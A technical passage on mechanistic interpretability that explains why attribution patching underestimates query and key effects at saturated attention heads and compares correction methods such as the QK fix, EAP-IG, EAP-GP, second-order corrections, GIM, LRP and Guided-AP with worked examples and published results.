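| Nothing | 0 | 0.018 |
| The query only | 0 | 0.018 |
| The second key only | 0 | 0.018 |
| Both | 8 | 0.982 |

In this row, replacing both vectors moves nearly all the attention, but replacing either one alone does nothing. The QK fix estimates zero for each vector, which matches activation patching, so there is no approximation error. Verification would also miss the joint effect, because it too patches one node at a time.

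Trained models rely on this kind of matching. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) say that high attention scores result from query and key features aligning in a small subspace. Another of Kamath and colleagues' prompts mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later "Aunt Mary", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sue". Query features for "Mary" interact with key features that mark the token after "Mary".

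Patching one node at a time can still detect many of these matches. If the noise prompt replaces "Mary" with another name in both places, patching only the query breaks the match and may reduce the head's attention to "Sue". Single-node patching misses effects where the noise prompt contains a match that the clean prompt lacks. Patching clean values into the noise run has the opposite problem, because restoring the clean match may require patching both the query and the key.

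Patching random sets of nodes doesn't easily reveal these pairs either. In Kramár and colleagues' subsampling method, each set includes a given node with a probability of 1% or 3%. Under their simple model of pairwise interactions, a node's estimated effect includes only that fraction of its interactions. If two nodes have no effect separately but an effect of 1 together, their interaction would therefore add 0.01 or 0.03 to each node's estimate.

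Testing every query-key pair within each head of Pythia-12B would take 172,800 forward passes on a 15-token prompt and about 756 million on a 1,024-token prompt. The shortcut for keys could greatly reduce the compute needed for a first search. For each row, it would start with the attention weights that the noise query produces with the clean keys, then replace one key at a time. Subtracting the separate query and key estimates from the combined estimate leaves an estimate of their interaction in that row. This takes $O(T^2)$ work per head, like the ordinary fix, though Kramár and colleagues don't test it.

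Several earlier nodes can also combine to change a single key. Suppose four neurons each lower the dominant score in the 6, 0, 0 row by 1.5. Patching one lowers the dominant weight by only 0.017, while patching all four lowers it by 0.66. An exact patch of any one neuron would have little effect through this head, and the edge version of the fix would correctly estimate a small effect.

### Does most of the error arise further downstream?

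Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from nonlinearity in the rest of the network, which fixes at the patched component do not correct. They count AtP\* among the methods that correct only local nonlinearity.

The evidence comes from MLP neurons patched before the activation function. The study compared the curvature of the activation function $f$ at the neuron's input $z$ with the curvature of the metric with respect to $z$. The metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger across three model families, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the curvature of $f$ gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

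These figures don't separate local from downstream error. If $a = f(z)$ is the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2\mathcal{L}}{dz^2} = f''(z)\,\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{da} + f'(z)^2\,\frac{d^2\mathcal{L}}{da^2}$$

The first term comes from the activation function and the second from the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang's local measure is $f''(z)$, without the downstream slope $d\mathcal{L}/da$. Suppose three neurons all have $f''(z) = 0.5$, but their downstream slopes are 2, −1 and 0.1. If the rest of the network were linear, their network-level curvatures would be 1, −0.5 and 0.05. The local measure would be the same for all three, so it couldn't predict these differences, even though all the curvature came from the activation function. Including the slope could make the measured gap larger or smaller.

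Comparing errors before and after the activation function separates the two sources better, because the true effect is the same at both points. In Pythia-2.8B, as in Pythia-410M, most of the error disappears after the function, with the median falling from 35.4% to 6.2%. Most of the error for these neurons therefore seems to be local.

The experiment also didn't measure the attention softmax. The QK fix recomputes the whole softmax exactly rather than adding a curvature correction, so it works even in the earlier two-position example, where adding the second-order term barely helped.

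The objection does apply to everything after the attention weights. The error in a plain estimate for a query or key has two parts:

$$I - \hat{I}_{\text{AtP}} = \big(\hat{I}_{\text{QK}} - \hat{I}_{\text{AtP}}\big) + \big(I - \hat{I}_{\text{QK}}\big)$$

The fix removes the part of the error that comes from the head's own softmax and leaves the part that comes from the rest of the network. If the true effect in the three-position query example were −2.2, with a plain estimate of −0.12 and a corrected one of −2.98, the fix would remove an error of −2.86 and leave one of 0.78.

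Zhang and Wang's measurements on head outputs give some idea of how large the remaining error can be. For a query, the corrected estimate equals the change in the head's output times the gradient there:

$$\sum_j \Delta\alpha_{ij}\,g_{ij} = \Delta z_i \cdot \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}$$

It therefore has the same form as a plain estimate for a head output, and the same downstream nonlinearities affect both. The median error for head outputs was between 4.1% and 7.4% in four models. Errors were often larger for the most important heads. Across 14 model-task combinations, the average error on the top five ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread in true effects. These figures are only a rough guide to errors for queries, since patching a head's output also replaces the information it copies.

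When attribution patching underestimated a head in GPT-2 Small more than fourfold, the error clearly arose downstream, because replacing the head's output bypasses its own softmax. Zhang and Wang don't trace which later component caused the error. A later head's softmax could have contributed, in which case this is the same problem that affects neurons acting through saturated heads.

Large downstream errors may be limited to a few components. In a GPT-2 example, Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and that each component's error tended to recur across prompts for the same task.

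## Other corrections and what each does at a saturated head

The QK fix recomputes one softmax exactly and uses a single gradient to approximate the rest of the network. Other methods correct attribution patching by taking gradients at several points, accounting for curvature, changing the backward pass or learning from a few exact patches. Few target saturated attention, and their published tests mostly evaluate heads, neurons or whole circuits rather than individual queries and keys.

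The earlier two-position example can be used to compare the methods. A patch moves the score gap from 8 to −4, and the weight on the first position, which is also the metric, falls by 0.98. Plain attribution patching estimates a change of −0.004. The QK fix recovers the full −0.98 exactly, because nothing comes after the softmax. This makes the example the easiest possible case for the QK fix, and it tests only whether a method can handle saturation in the head's own softmax.

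### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, replaces the slope at the clean value with the average slope on the way to the noise value. With $S$ steps, the estimate for one node is

$$\hat{I}_{\text{IG}}(n) = \delta^{\top}\,\frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} \nabla f\!\left(a' + \tfrac{j}{S}(a - a')\right)$$

where $a$ is the clean value, $a'$ the noise value and $\delta = a' - a$. If only this node moves, the estimate approaches the true effect as the number of steps grows, by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

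In the example with five steps, the slopes at gaps of −1.6, 0.8, 3.2, 5.6 and 8 are 0.140, 0.214, 0.038, 0.004 and 0.0003, which average 0.079. Multiplying by −12 gives an estimate of −0.95, and ten steps give −0.97. The points in the flat region add almost nothing to the estimate, which is correct because the weight barely changes there.

The steps must be close enough together to land on the steep part of the softmax, which is only about six units of score wide. If a patch moves the gap from 30 to −30, five steps are 12 units apart, and the two closest to zero fall at 6 and −6. The estimate is then −0.06, although the true change is −1.00.

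The main problem with per-node integrated gradients is compute. Each node needs its own path, and each step takes a forward and a backward pass, so five steps take the equivalent of about 15 forward passes per node. Activation patching gives the exact answer in one forward pass, so per-node integrated gradients is no use as a shortcut, though Zhang and Wang use it as a standard of accuracy for other methods. They estimate that ten steps for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 25 GPU-days per task.

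EAP-IG avoids this extra compute by moving all components at once. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed and colleagues tested, applies attribution patching to connections. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov added integrated gradients to it in 2024. Each step moves the whole model part of the way from one prompt to the other, and a single backward pass gives the slopes for every component. Five steps take about as much compute as 15 forward passes, however many components there are.

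However, EAP-IG no longer estimates the effect of changing one node alone. Suppose that in the two-position example the noise prompt lowers both keys' scores by 12. Patching only the first key has a true effect of −0.98. But EAP-IG moves both keys together, so the gap between their scores stays at 8 and the slope stays at 0.000335 along the whole path. It therefore estimates the first key's effect as −0.004. EAP-IG can miss a key as badly as plain attribution patching when the head attends to the same position throughout.

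Suppose the noise prompt lowers the first score by 12 and raises the second by 12. The gap then goes from 8 to −16, and with enough steps each key gets half of the total change, or −0.50. Changing either key alone would have an effect of −0.98. Underestimating each effect by about half matters much less for ranking.

One clear advantage of EAP-IG over the QK fix is that it also corrects the estimates for earlier nodes. In the previous section's example, a neuron lowered a saturated head's dominant score from 6 to 0 and changed the metric by −1.65. Attribution patching estimated this change as −0.07, with or without the QK fix. Five-step EAP-IG gives a closer estimate of −1.30 if nothing else affects the head's attention row, because its integration path takes the head out of the flat region of the softmax.

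### Letting the gradient choose the path

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argue that EAP-IG still takes too many of its gradients in flat regions. For one connection in GPT-2 on the name-completion task, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path. Their method, EAP-GP, replaces the straight path with one that depends on the model. Starting from the clean activation, it repeats these steps:

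1. Measure the squared distance between the model's output with the current activation and its output with the noise activation.
2. Compute the gradient of that distance with respect to the activation.
3. Move the activation against this gradient by a step of length 1.

It then averages the metric's gradient over the points visited and multiplies by the difference between the two activations.

The two-position example has only one dimension, so the path must cross the flat region and only the spacing of the steps can change. Five steps of length 1 take the gap to 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, stopping before the steepest part of the curve, and give an estimate of −0.17. Steps long enough to reach −4 would give −0.99. A real query has many dimensions, so the path can turn. How far a step of length 1 moves the attention scores also depends on the size of the keys.

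EAP-GP also lacks the guarantee that makes integrated gradients accurate, because it averages gradients along a curved path but multiplies the average by the straight-line difference. Adding steps therefore does not necessarily bring the estimate closer to the true effect. In the published tests, using more than five steps sometimes made the results worse.

Those tests score circuits. For each method, Zhang, Dong and colleagues keep the connections with the largest estimates, give all the others their noise values, and measure how much of the model's performance survives. A score of 100% means that the circuit performs as well as the full model, and 0% means that it does no better than the model on the noise prompt. These are the results for GPT-2 Small with 97.5% of the connections removed:

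| Task | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 56.9% | 62.5% | 80.1% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 75.9% | 84.6% | 96.1% |
| Gendered pronouns | 90.1% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| Countries from capitals | 60.5% | 91.6% | 93.7% |
| Category names (hypernyms) | 45.6% | 55.6% | 67.2% |
| Greater-than (years) | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

EAP-GP beats EAP-IG by almost 18 percentage points on name completion, and by about 12 on subject-verb agreement and category names. The two are close on the other tasks. The paper is inconsistent about the greater-than task, since another of its tables shows EAP-GP at 99.8% and EAP-IG at 97.6% at the same sparsity.

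EAP-GP's advantage over EAP-IG shrinks in larger models. With about 97.6% of connections removed, its largest gain is 9.7 points in GPT-2 Medium and 4.9 in GPT-2 XL, both on category names. Its adaptive path also makes it slower. On name completion in GPT-2 Small, EAP took 13 seconds, EAP-IG took 50 and EAP-GP took 233.

GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections in these tests, which is the total when every head has separate query, key and value inputs. By that count, 20,880 of them (64%) lead into queries or keys, so the results are relevant to where heads attend. But a single score for a whole circuit doesn't show which queries or keys a method recovered.

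### Adding curvature

Zhang and Wang keep the second term of the Taylor expansion, which plain attribution patching drops:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{HVP}}(n) = \delta^{\top}\nabla f(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

The formula needs only the product of $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, with $\delta$. This Hessian-vector product (HVP) can be computed without building $H$, which would be far too large. One backward pass gives the gradient. Taking the dot product of that gradient with $\delta$ and running a second backward pass through the result gives $H\delta$.

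One step of this correction barely helps in the earlier two-position example. It adds only −0.024 to the estimate, because the curvature at a saturated head, like the gradient, is close to zero.

Taking several shorter steps works much better. The multi-step version divides the patch into $K$ equal parts and recomputes the slope and curvature at the start of each:

$$\hat{I}_{K}(n) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\frac{1}{K}\,\delta^{\top}\nabla f(a_k) + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top}H(a_k)\,\delta\right], \qquad a_k = a + \tfrac{k}{K}\,\delta$$

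Five steps, starting at gaps of 8, 5.6, 3.2, 0.8 and −1.6, give an estimate of −1.03, with −0.95 from the slopes and −0.08 from the curvature. They take ten backward passes. Integrated gradients with ten passes gives −0.97, slightly closer to the true value of −0.98.

In trained models, the second-order correction often removes much of the error. The table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects across all heads:

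| Model and task | Plain AtP | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, name completion | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, name completion | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, name completion | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

On Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error. Zhang and Wang explain that the patches there are too large for the Taylor series to converge. The same is true of the two-position example. But one step moves the GPT-2 head that plain attribution patching ranked 27th up to 12th, closer to its true rank of 7th.

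Across nine combinations of model and task, the five-step version of the correction was significantly more accurate than integrated gradients with the same compute on two, and about equal on the other seven. These tests replace head outputs, so they don't measure how well the correction handles a query or key in its own head.

The cost depends on what exactly the method computes. To correct one node in isolation, one needs a product with that node's own $\delta$, so each node needs its own backward passes. An exact patch is then cheaper. Zhang and Wang also describe computing one product for all components together and reading off each component's part. But the part for node $i$ is

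$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^{\top}\sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

which includes its interactions with every other node that moves. If two nodes have no curvature of their own but an interaction of 1, each gets a correction of 0.5, although neither needs one on its own. The batched version is fast, but it shares EAP-IG's problem of mixing joint effects into single-node estimates.

### A score that flags unreliable estimates

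Even when one step doesn't repair the estimate, it can show that something is wrong. The reliability score of Zhang and Wang compares the size of the curvature term with the size of the plain estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat{I}_{\text{AtP}}|}$$

They suggest distrusting estimates with a score above about 0.3. In the two-position example, the score is 0.024 / 0.004, or about 6, so it clearly flags the node.

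The score works here because saturation shrinks the slope and the curvature by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. In a heavily saturated row with two positions, the score is almost exactly half the change in the gap between their attention scores. If a gap of 20 closes by 12, the score is also 6, even though the plain estimate is smaller still. Any patch that moves the gap by more than about 0.6 crosses the threshold.

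However, the score also flags saturated nodes with negligible effects. If the patch widens the gap from 8 to 20, the score is again 6, but the true change is only +0.0003. In a model with many saturated heads, the reliability score could flag many queries and keys without showing which ones matter.

False alarms are common in the published test too. In a sample of heads and neurons from Pythia-410M, the threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the estimates. It caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong. Another experiment on the same model flagged 7% at the same threshold, so the share flagged probably depends a lot on the components and prompts tested.

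Zhang and Wang give an infinite score to any node whose plain estimate is exactly zero. This would flag every node whose value is the same on both prompts. Those nodes have no true effect, so it makes sense to remove them first.

### Flattening the softmax in the backward pass

Edin and colleagues designed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) for attention self-repair, in which positions with similar values make up for one another. GIM leaves the forward pass alone and makes three changes to the backward pass:

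- **Softmax temperature:** It divides the attention scores by 2, recomputes the softmax, and uses these flatter weights to calculate the gradient.
- **Layer normalisation:** It treats the scale by which the model normalises each vector as a constant.
- **Products:** It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that may both depend on an earlier component, such as queries and keys.

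None of these needs extra passes, so GIM takes about as much compute as plain attribution patching.

In the two-position example, a temperature of 2 reduces the gap from 8 to 4, where the slope is 0.0177. The estimate becomes −0.21, which is about 53 times the plain estimate but still 4.6 times too small. (It would be half as large if the code also divided the gradient by the temperature.) The gradient on a query or key passes through two products where GIM halves it, which reduces the estimate from −0.21 to −0.05.

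The halving makes sense for an earlier component that changes both the query and the key, because the gradient counts that change twice. In an example from Edin and colleagues, the true change is 180 but the gradient estimate is 360. A patch to the query alone changes only one of the two factors, so there is no double count to remove.

An example with self-repair shows what the raised temperature does well. Take three positions with scores of 6, 6 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, and let the metric be the head's output. The first two positions each get almost half the attention. Lowering one or both of their scores by 12 has these effects:

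| Change | True change | Plain gradient | Gradient at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score only | −0.001 | −0.007 | −0.14 |
| First and second scores | −0.99 | −0.015 | −0.28 |

The flatter softmax gives a far better estimate for the joint change than the plain gradient does, though the estimate is still too small. Its estimate for the single change is more than 100 times too large. This trade-off is deliberate, because GIM is designed to credit components that matter together, but it introduces false positives when components are judged by their single-node effects.

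Edin and colleagues found that self-repair is common, with an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset. They counted an attention row as a case if it mattered for the output, at least two of its positions had weights above 0.01, and those positions had nearly equal gradients.

GIM matches or beats EAP-IG and plain EAP on two measures from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests circuits in several models. The first adds up how much of the model's performance circuits of different sizes recover, so higher is better. Across 11 combinations of model and task, GIM averaged 2.13, EAP-IG 1.56 and EAP 0.93. Scores can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out harmful connections can outperform the whole model. The second measure is the distance between the circuit's performance and the full model's, so lower is better. GIM and EAP-IG tied at 0.07,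 and EAP scored 0.08.

A high benchmark score doesn't mean that a method estimates single patches accurately. The benchmark also includes exact patching of individual connections, which has no approximation error at all:

| Model and task | Exact patching | GIM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, name completion | 2.30 | 2.24 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, name completion | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.85 | 2.47 |

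The benchmark tests a circuit by removing many connections at once, so a method built to estimate joint effects has an advantage over exact patching. If the benchmark instead scored accuracy on single connections, no method could reliably beat exact patching.

In tests of single heads, by contrast, Zhang and Wang found that GIM estimated the effects of the most important heads significantly less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On name completion in GPT-2 Small, GIM raised the error from 18% to 55%. In a smaller comparison that covered all the heads in Pythia-410M, however, GIM reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.6%. Both tests replace head outputs, so GIM's changes could act only on the layers after the head.

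It is also unclear how much of GIM's success comes from raising the softmax temperature. Edin and colleagues removed GIM's three changes one at a time, but tested the effect on input tokens rather than circuits. On yes-or-no questions with Llama-3.2 1B, removing the tokens that the full method ranked highest gave a score of 0.69 (higher is better). The score was 0.68 without the raised temperature, 0.45 without the halving and 0.36 without the layer normalisation change. Results on other models and datasets varied, but the temperature was often the least important of the three changes.

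The same researchers ran the softmax half of AtP\* as a baseline in three models. GIM did clearly better in the early layers, while EAP-IG was slightly ahead in the middle and late ones. But the researchers scored each layer's hidden states, and the published QK fix applies only to queries and keys. Their comparison therefore gives little evidence of how many missed queries and keys the fix recovers.

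### Holding the attention weights constant

Some methods avoid the softmax altogether. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the model's output, dividing it among the components of each layer. One version for transformers, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants, so all the credit at a head goes to the values. Every query and key gets exactly zero, including in the two-position example, so a search for the nodes that control attention misses every important query and key.

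A later version, AttnLRP, does pass credit through the softmax, but it uses a first-order expansion to do so. If a weight's credit is the weight times its gradient, $\alpha_j g_j$, the rule gives each score

$$s_j\big(\alpha_j g_j - \alpha_j \textstyle\sum_m \alpha_m g_m\big) = s_j\,\alpha_j\,(g_j - \bar{g})$$

This is the score multiplied by its ordinary gradient. It vanishes in a saturated row for the same reason as plain attribution patching.

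Ignoring the softmax can give better results than including it. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) measures how much BERT's output changes when one input token is removed, and correlates these changes with each method's scores. On short movie-review sentences, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP, which ignores the softmax, and 0.22 for AttnLRP, which includes it. On full-length reviews, the two were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Integrated gradients had a correlation close to zero on both sets of text.

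You et al. applied the constant-attention rule to some layers only and found that it helped most in the middle and late layers. They attribute this to the first-order expansion, which can't describe the large change that removing a token makes. Results were more mixed in a second test, which compared removing the highest-scored tokens first with removing the lowest-scored ones first. AttnLRP separated the two orders slightly better on the short sentences, while CP-LRP did so on the full reviews.

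Queries and keys may still be important despite this result. An input token affects the output through values, MLPs and the residual stream as well as through attention weights, so a method can leave out the weights and still rank tokens fairly well. If the method's estimate of the weights' effect is bad enough, leaving them out improves its total estimate. Tanyel and Ayvaz's finding that 90% of a patch's effect remained when attention weights were frozen fits this explanation.

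Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the attribution patching formula but, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, replaces the gradients with LRP's propagation coefficients. Its effect on queries and keys therefore depends on the rule it uses for attention. If that rule treats the attention weights as constant, RelP can't give queries and keys any credit.

### Explaining the scores instead of the output

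The QK attributions of Kamath and colleagues ask why a head gave a position a high attention score, and leave the effect on the output to other tools. They use sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite the residual stream as a sum of interpretable features. Because the score is a product of two linear functions of the residual stream, it breaks up exactly into one term for each pair of features:

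$$s = \sum_{f,h} a_f\, a_h\; v_f^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_h + \text{terms for biases and reconstruction errors}$$

Here $f$ indexes the features at the query position and $h$ those at the key position. Each feature has activation $a$ and direction $v$, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The calculation stops before the softmax, so saturation can't shrink any of the terms.

One of their prompts asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to pick the year World War II ended from three options. Their earlier method showed only that the model answered "B" because it attended to the "B" token. The QK attributions showed that the heads involved respond to a "correct answer" feature on the key side. The researchers tested this by weakening that feature on the right option, adding it to a wrong one and tracking the model's answer.

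In the two-position example, this method would explain the change of −12 in the score gap, feature by feature, but it gives no estimate of the change in the metric. It can therefore overstate a term's importance, whereas a gradient can understate it. Suppose the gap of 8 is the sum of terms 5, 2 and 1. The largest term accounts for 63% of the gap, but removing it lowers the first weight only from 0.9997 to 0.95, because the other terms still keep the head attending there.

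Kamath and colleagues note that attention depends on competition between positions, so a full explanation must also cover why the head did not attend elsewhere. Their method computes the scores for those positions, but finding the important inhibitory terms still takes manual inspection. They also had to intervene on 3% to 10% of the heads at once to change the model's answer on the "Aunt Sally" prompt. They suspect that other heads compensate when one stops attending, and freezing the attention of the remaining heads cut the number needed by more than half. Such compensation would make the true effect of a single query small, so activation patching would miss that query too.

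### Learning corrections from a few exact patches

Guided-AP, from Zhang and colleagues, patches a small number of components exactly, compares the results with the plain estimates, and uses the errors to correct the estimates for the remaining components. It doesn't try to model the network's nonlinearity.

On a single prompt, it works as follows:

1. Sort the components by the size of their plain estimates and divide them into equal groups.
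2. Patch a few components from each group, and take the median of their errors.
3. Add this median to the estimate of every component that remains unpatched.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on exact patches of the components with the largest estimates.

On three tasks, this lowered the average error for MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same running time only to verify the largest estimates.

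Adding the same number to every estimate can't recover a rare false negative. If the median error is −0.01, the estimate in the two-position example moves from −0.004 to −0.014, and its neighbours in the ranking move by the same amount. The method finds the node only if that node is among the ones it randomly patches. With 100 random patches among the 11,520 query and key nodes in the drink prompt on Pythia-410M, the chance is below 1%.

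A more useful version of Guided-AP learns from earlier prompts for the same task. It records each component's average error on calibration prompts and adds it to that component's average estimate on new prompts. For attention heads on factual completion, this correction reduced the error of the average effects by 75% to 79%. If a query's head is saturated on every prompt and the query's error is always close to −0.98, the learned correction would also be close to −0.98.

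That requires exact patches of the query on the calibration prompts. Zhang and colleagues warn that the correction can increase the error unless its measurements are representative of each component. When they used earlier prompts to choose which heads to verify, they switched the correction off because they had measured mostly heads with large estimates. Calibration of that kind would skip the queries and keys that attribution patching scores near zero. Measuring every query and key on several calibration prompts is feasible in a small model but takes a lot of compute in a large one. Guided-AP also has to run on enough prompts to make up for the compute spent on calibration. Zhang and colleagues project that this takes up to a few thousand prompts for correcting averages and up to tens of thousands for choosing what to verify.

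### The methods side by side

The table gives compute in forward passes per prompt pair and counts a backward pass as two. For comparison, an exact patch takes one forward pass per node.

| Method | What it estimates for a query or key | Approximate compute | Two-position example (true change −0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attribution patching | Effect of the node alone, from one slope | 4 in total | −0.004 |
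| QK fix | Effect of the node alone, with the head's softmax exact | Less than 6 in total | −0.98 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | Effect of the node alone | 15 per node | −0.95 |
| EAP-IG, 5 steps | The node's share of a joint change | 15 in total | −0.95 if no other node affects the row, −0.004 if the gap stays at 8 |
| EAP-GP, 5 steps | Average slope on an adaptive path, times the change | Nearly 5 times the running time of EAP-IG | −0.17 with steps of length 1, −0.99 if they reach the noise value |
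| Second-order correction, 1 step | Effect of the node alone, with curvature | 5 per node | −0.03, with a reliability score of 6 |
| Second-order correction, 5 steps | Effect of the node alone, with curvature | 25 per node | −1.03 |
| GIM | Roughly, the effect of changing several scores together | 4 in total | −0.21 from the softmax change, −0.05 with the halving |
| Constant attention weights | Nothing, because all credit goes to the values | 4 in total | 0 |
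| QK attributions | Contributions to the attention score | Needs trained sparse autoencoders | Explains the score change of −12, not the metric |
| Guided-AP, one prompt | Plain estimate plus a shared correction | 4 plus the exact patches | Close to −0.004, unless it patches the node |
| Guided-AP, many prompts | Plain estimate plus the node's usual error | 4, after calibration | About −0.98 if calibration measured the same error |

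## Checking a run for queries and keys still missed

Even with the QK fix, a query or key with a large true effect can rank too low for verification to reach it. The checks below start with numbers the fix has already computed and end with a statistical test that can take thousands of forward passes.

### Large attention changes with low estimates

A query or key acts only through its head's attention weights. If patching it leaves every weight unchanged, its true effect is exactly zero and a low score is right. The nodes to worry about are those that move the weights a lot and still get a low estimate. When Kramár and colleagues colour the nodes in their CITY-PP ranking, they use the largest change in any attention weight, which the QK fix makes available for every query and key:

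$$D(n) = \max_{i,j}\,|\Delta\alpha_{ij}|$$

For a query, this is the largest difference between the patched and clean weights in its row. For a key at position $t$, only the weight on position $t$ in each row needs checking. The other positions in the row share whatever attention position $t$ gains or loses, so none of their weights can change by more.

The scan takes the nodes that rank too low for verification and sorts them by $D(n)$. In the earlier three-position example, the query, the first key and the second key have $D(n)$ values of 0.99, 0.66 and 0.50, although their plain estimates are −0.12, −0.07 and −0.04. Running the scan on the plain ranking shows which nodes the fix had a chance to recover, while running it on the corrected ranking lists the nodes that may still be missed.

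On long prompts, the largest change in any single attention weight can understate a query's effect. Suppose a row spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 positions, and a new query moves all of it evenly onto 500 of them. Each weight changes by only 0.001, but half the attention has moved. Half the sum of the absolute changes in the row, 0.5 here, is a better measure for such queries.

The reliability score from the previous section is less useful here because it divides by the plain estimate. Zhang and Wang recommend absolute error bounds when that estimate is near zero.

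### Why a score is low

A large attention change doesn't prove that a node matters. Most of the possible explanations for a low score can be tested with stored values:

| What the run shows | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The query or key is the same on both prompts | The patch changes nothing, so the true effect is zero | Subtract the two stored vectors |
| The vectors differ, but the weights barely move | The patch is too weak to redirect the head | Compare the clean and patched weights |
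| The weights move, the plain estimate is low and the corrected one is high | Saturated attention or an ignored key | Check whether the clean weight is near 1 or near 0 |
| The weights move, but the head output barely changes | The positions involved have nearly the same value vector | Compute the change in head output, $\sum_j \Delta\alpha_{ij}v_j$ |
| The head output changes, but the corrected estimate is low | The metric doesn't depend on that output, or the gradient misses the dependence | Patch the node exactly |
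| The estimate jumps when GradDrop drops a particular layer | Effects along different paths nearly cancel | Patch the node exactly |
| A key has large contributions of opposite sign in different rows | The rows nearly cancel in the total | List the contributions by row, then patch the key exactly |

If the query is the same on both prompts, its low score is correct, but finding out whether the query matters requires a different noise prompt.

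The low score is also right when attention moves between positions with the same value vector. Suppose the first two positions in the three-position example had the same value vector, so that the weight gradients were 2, 2 and 0. The noise query would still move 99% of the attention from the first position to the second, but the head would copy the same information, so both the corrected estimate and the true effect would be zero.

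The hardest case is when a head's output changes but the corrected estimate stays low. The gradient at that output may be small because nothing later uses the information, or because a later head that uses it is saturated. The stored values can't distinguish these explanations, so telling them apart takes one forward pass with the node actually patched. If the patch has a large effect, the node is a false negative that the fix did not recover.

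### Patching with attention free and frozen

Once an exact patch has shown that a node matters, a second run can show how much of its effect depends on later attention weights. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeat the patch using the attention weights from the unpatched run for every head from the first block that reads the patched state onward. The remaining effect must pass through values, MLPs and the residual stream.

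For a query or key, the patched head itself has to stay free. Freezing its weights would remove the whole effect, which is useful only as a test of the code. With the heads in later layers frozen and this one free, there are two main outcomes:

- **The effect barely changes.** Later attention weights matter little, so the only softmax that matters is the one that the fix recomputes. If the corrected estimate is still wrong, the error probably comes from somewhere else, such as an MLP.
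- **The effect mostly disappears.** The node works by redirecting later heads. AtP\* still uses a plain gradient for that step, so it can miss the node, and other nodes that act through the same heads are at risk too.

The same comparison works for neurons and other earlier nodes, with every later head frozen.

In the result from Tanyel and Ayvaz mentioned earlier, whole-state patches kept 0.90 of their effect with attention frozen. This figure is a total over 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region, from 78 tasks in six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters. The tasks include grammatical agreement, sentiment, factual recall and name completion. A total like this can hide individual places where attention carries most of the effect.

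The share of a patch's effect that runs through attention also depends on what the patch replaces. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judges a movie review and is patched at the word "cherished" in layer 10. Replacing the whole state there moved the answer by 9% of the effect of switching the entire input. Replacing only a direction trained to change the answer moved it by 86%, and freezing attention cut that to 9%. For such trained directions, freezing attention removed a median of 57% to 72% of the effect, depending on the model, on two kinds of grammatical task, one of which tests whether a word such as "no" allows a later "any" or "ever". It removed only 16% to 26% on tasks that test agreement between subjects and verbs or pronouns.

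Some behaviours depend almost entirely on where heads attend. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) studies Ouro, a looped model, which runs the same layers several times. On an eight-step task, Ouro got 251 of 256 answers right when steered by altering its internal state, and none right without steering. Copying only the attention patterns from the steered run into the unsteered one gave 248 right answers. Copying the unsteered patterns into the steered run gave none, as did copying only the steered values into the unsteered run. In another model, D8L6, the steered patterns raised accuracy on a one-step task from 39.2% to 61.6%, so attention accounted for only part of the effect there.

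*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong et al., 2026) describes a similar case in ordinary language models. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions along with text arguing for a wrong answer. In all four model families they tested, a few heads in the middle layers copied whichever option they attended to, and successful persuasion redirected those heads to the wrong option. Someone studying such a behaviour can't use the 0.90 figure to justify ignoring queries and keys.

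### An upper limit on what verification missed

The next step is to patch the top $K$ nodes exactly, adding any suspicious nodes from the scan. This still leaves tens of thousands of nodes untested. Kramár and colleagues propose a statistical test that puts an upper limit on the largest effect among them:

1. Choose a random subset of the unverified nodes, including each with a small probability $p$.
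2. Patch the whole subset at once and record the change in the metric.
3. Repeat this $m$ times with new subsets. With many prompt pairs, draw a random pair each time.
4. For each node, subtract the average change in the runs without it from the average in the runs with it. Call the difference $d_n$.
5. Use Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that their groups are equally variable, to find how large the node's true effect could plausibly be.

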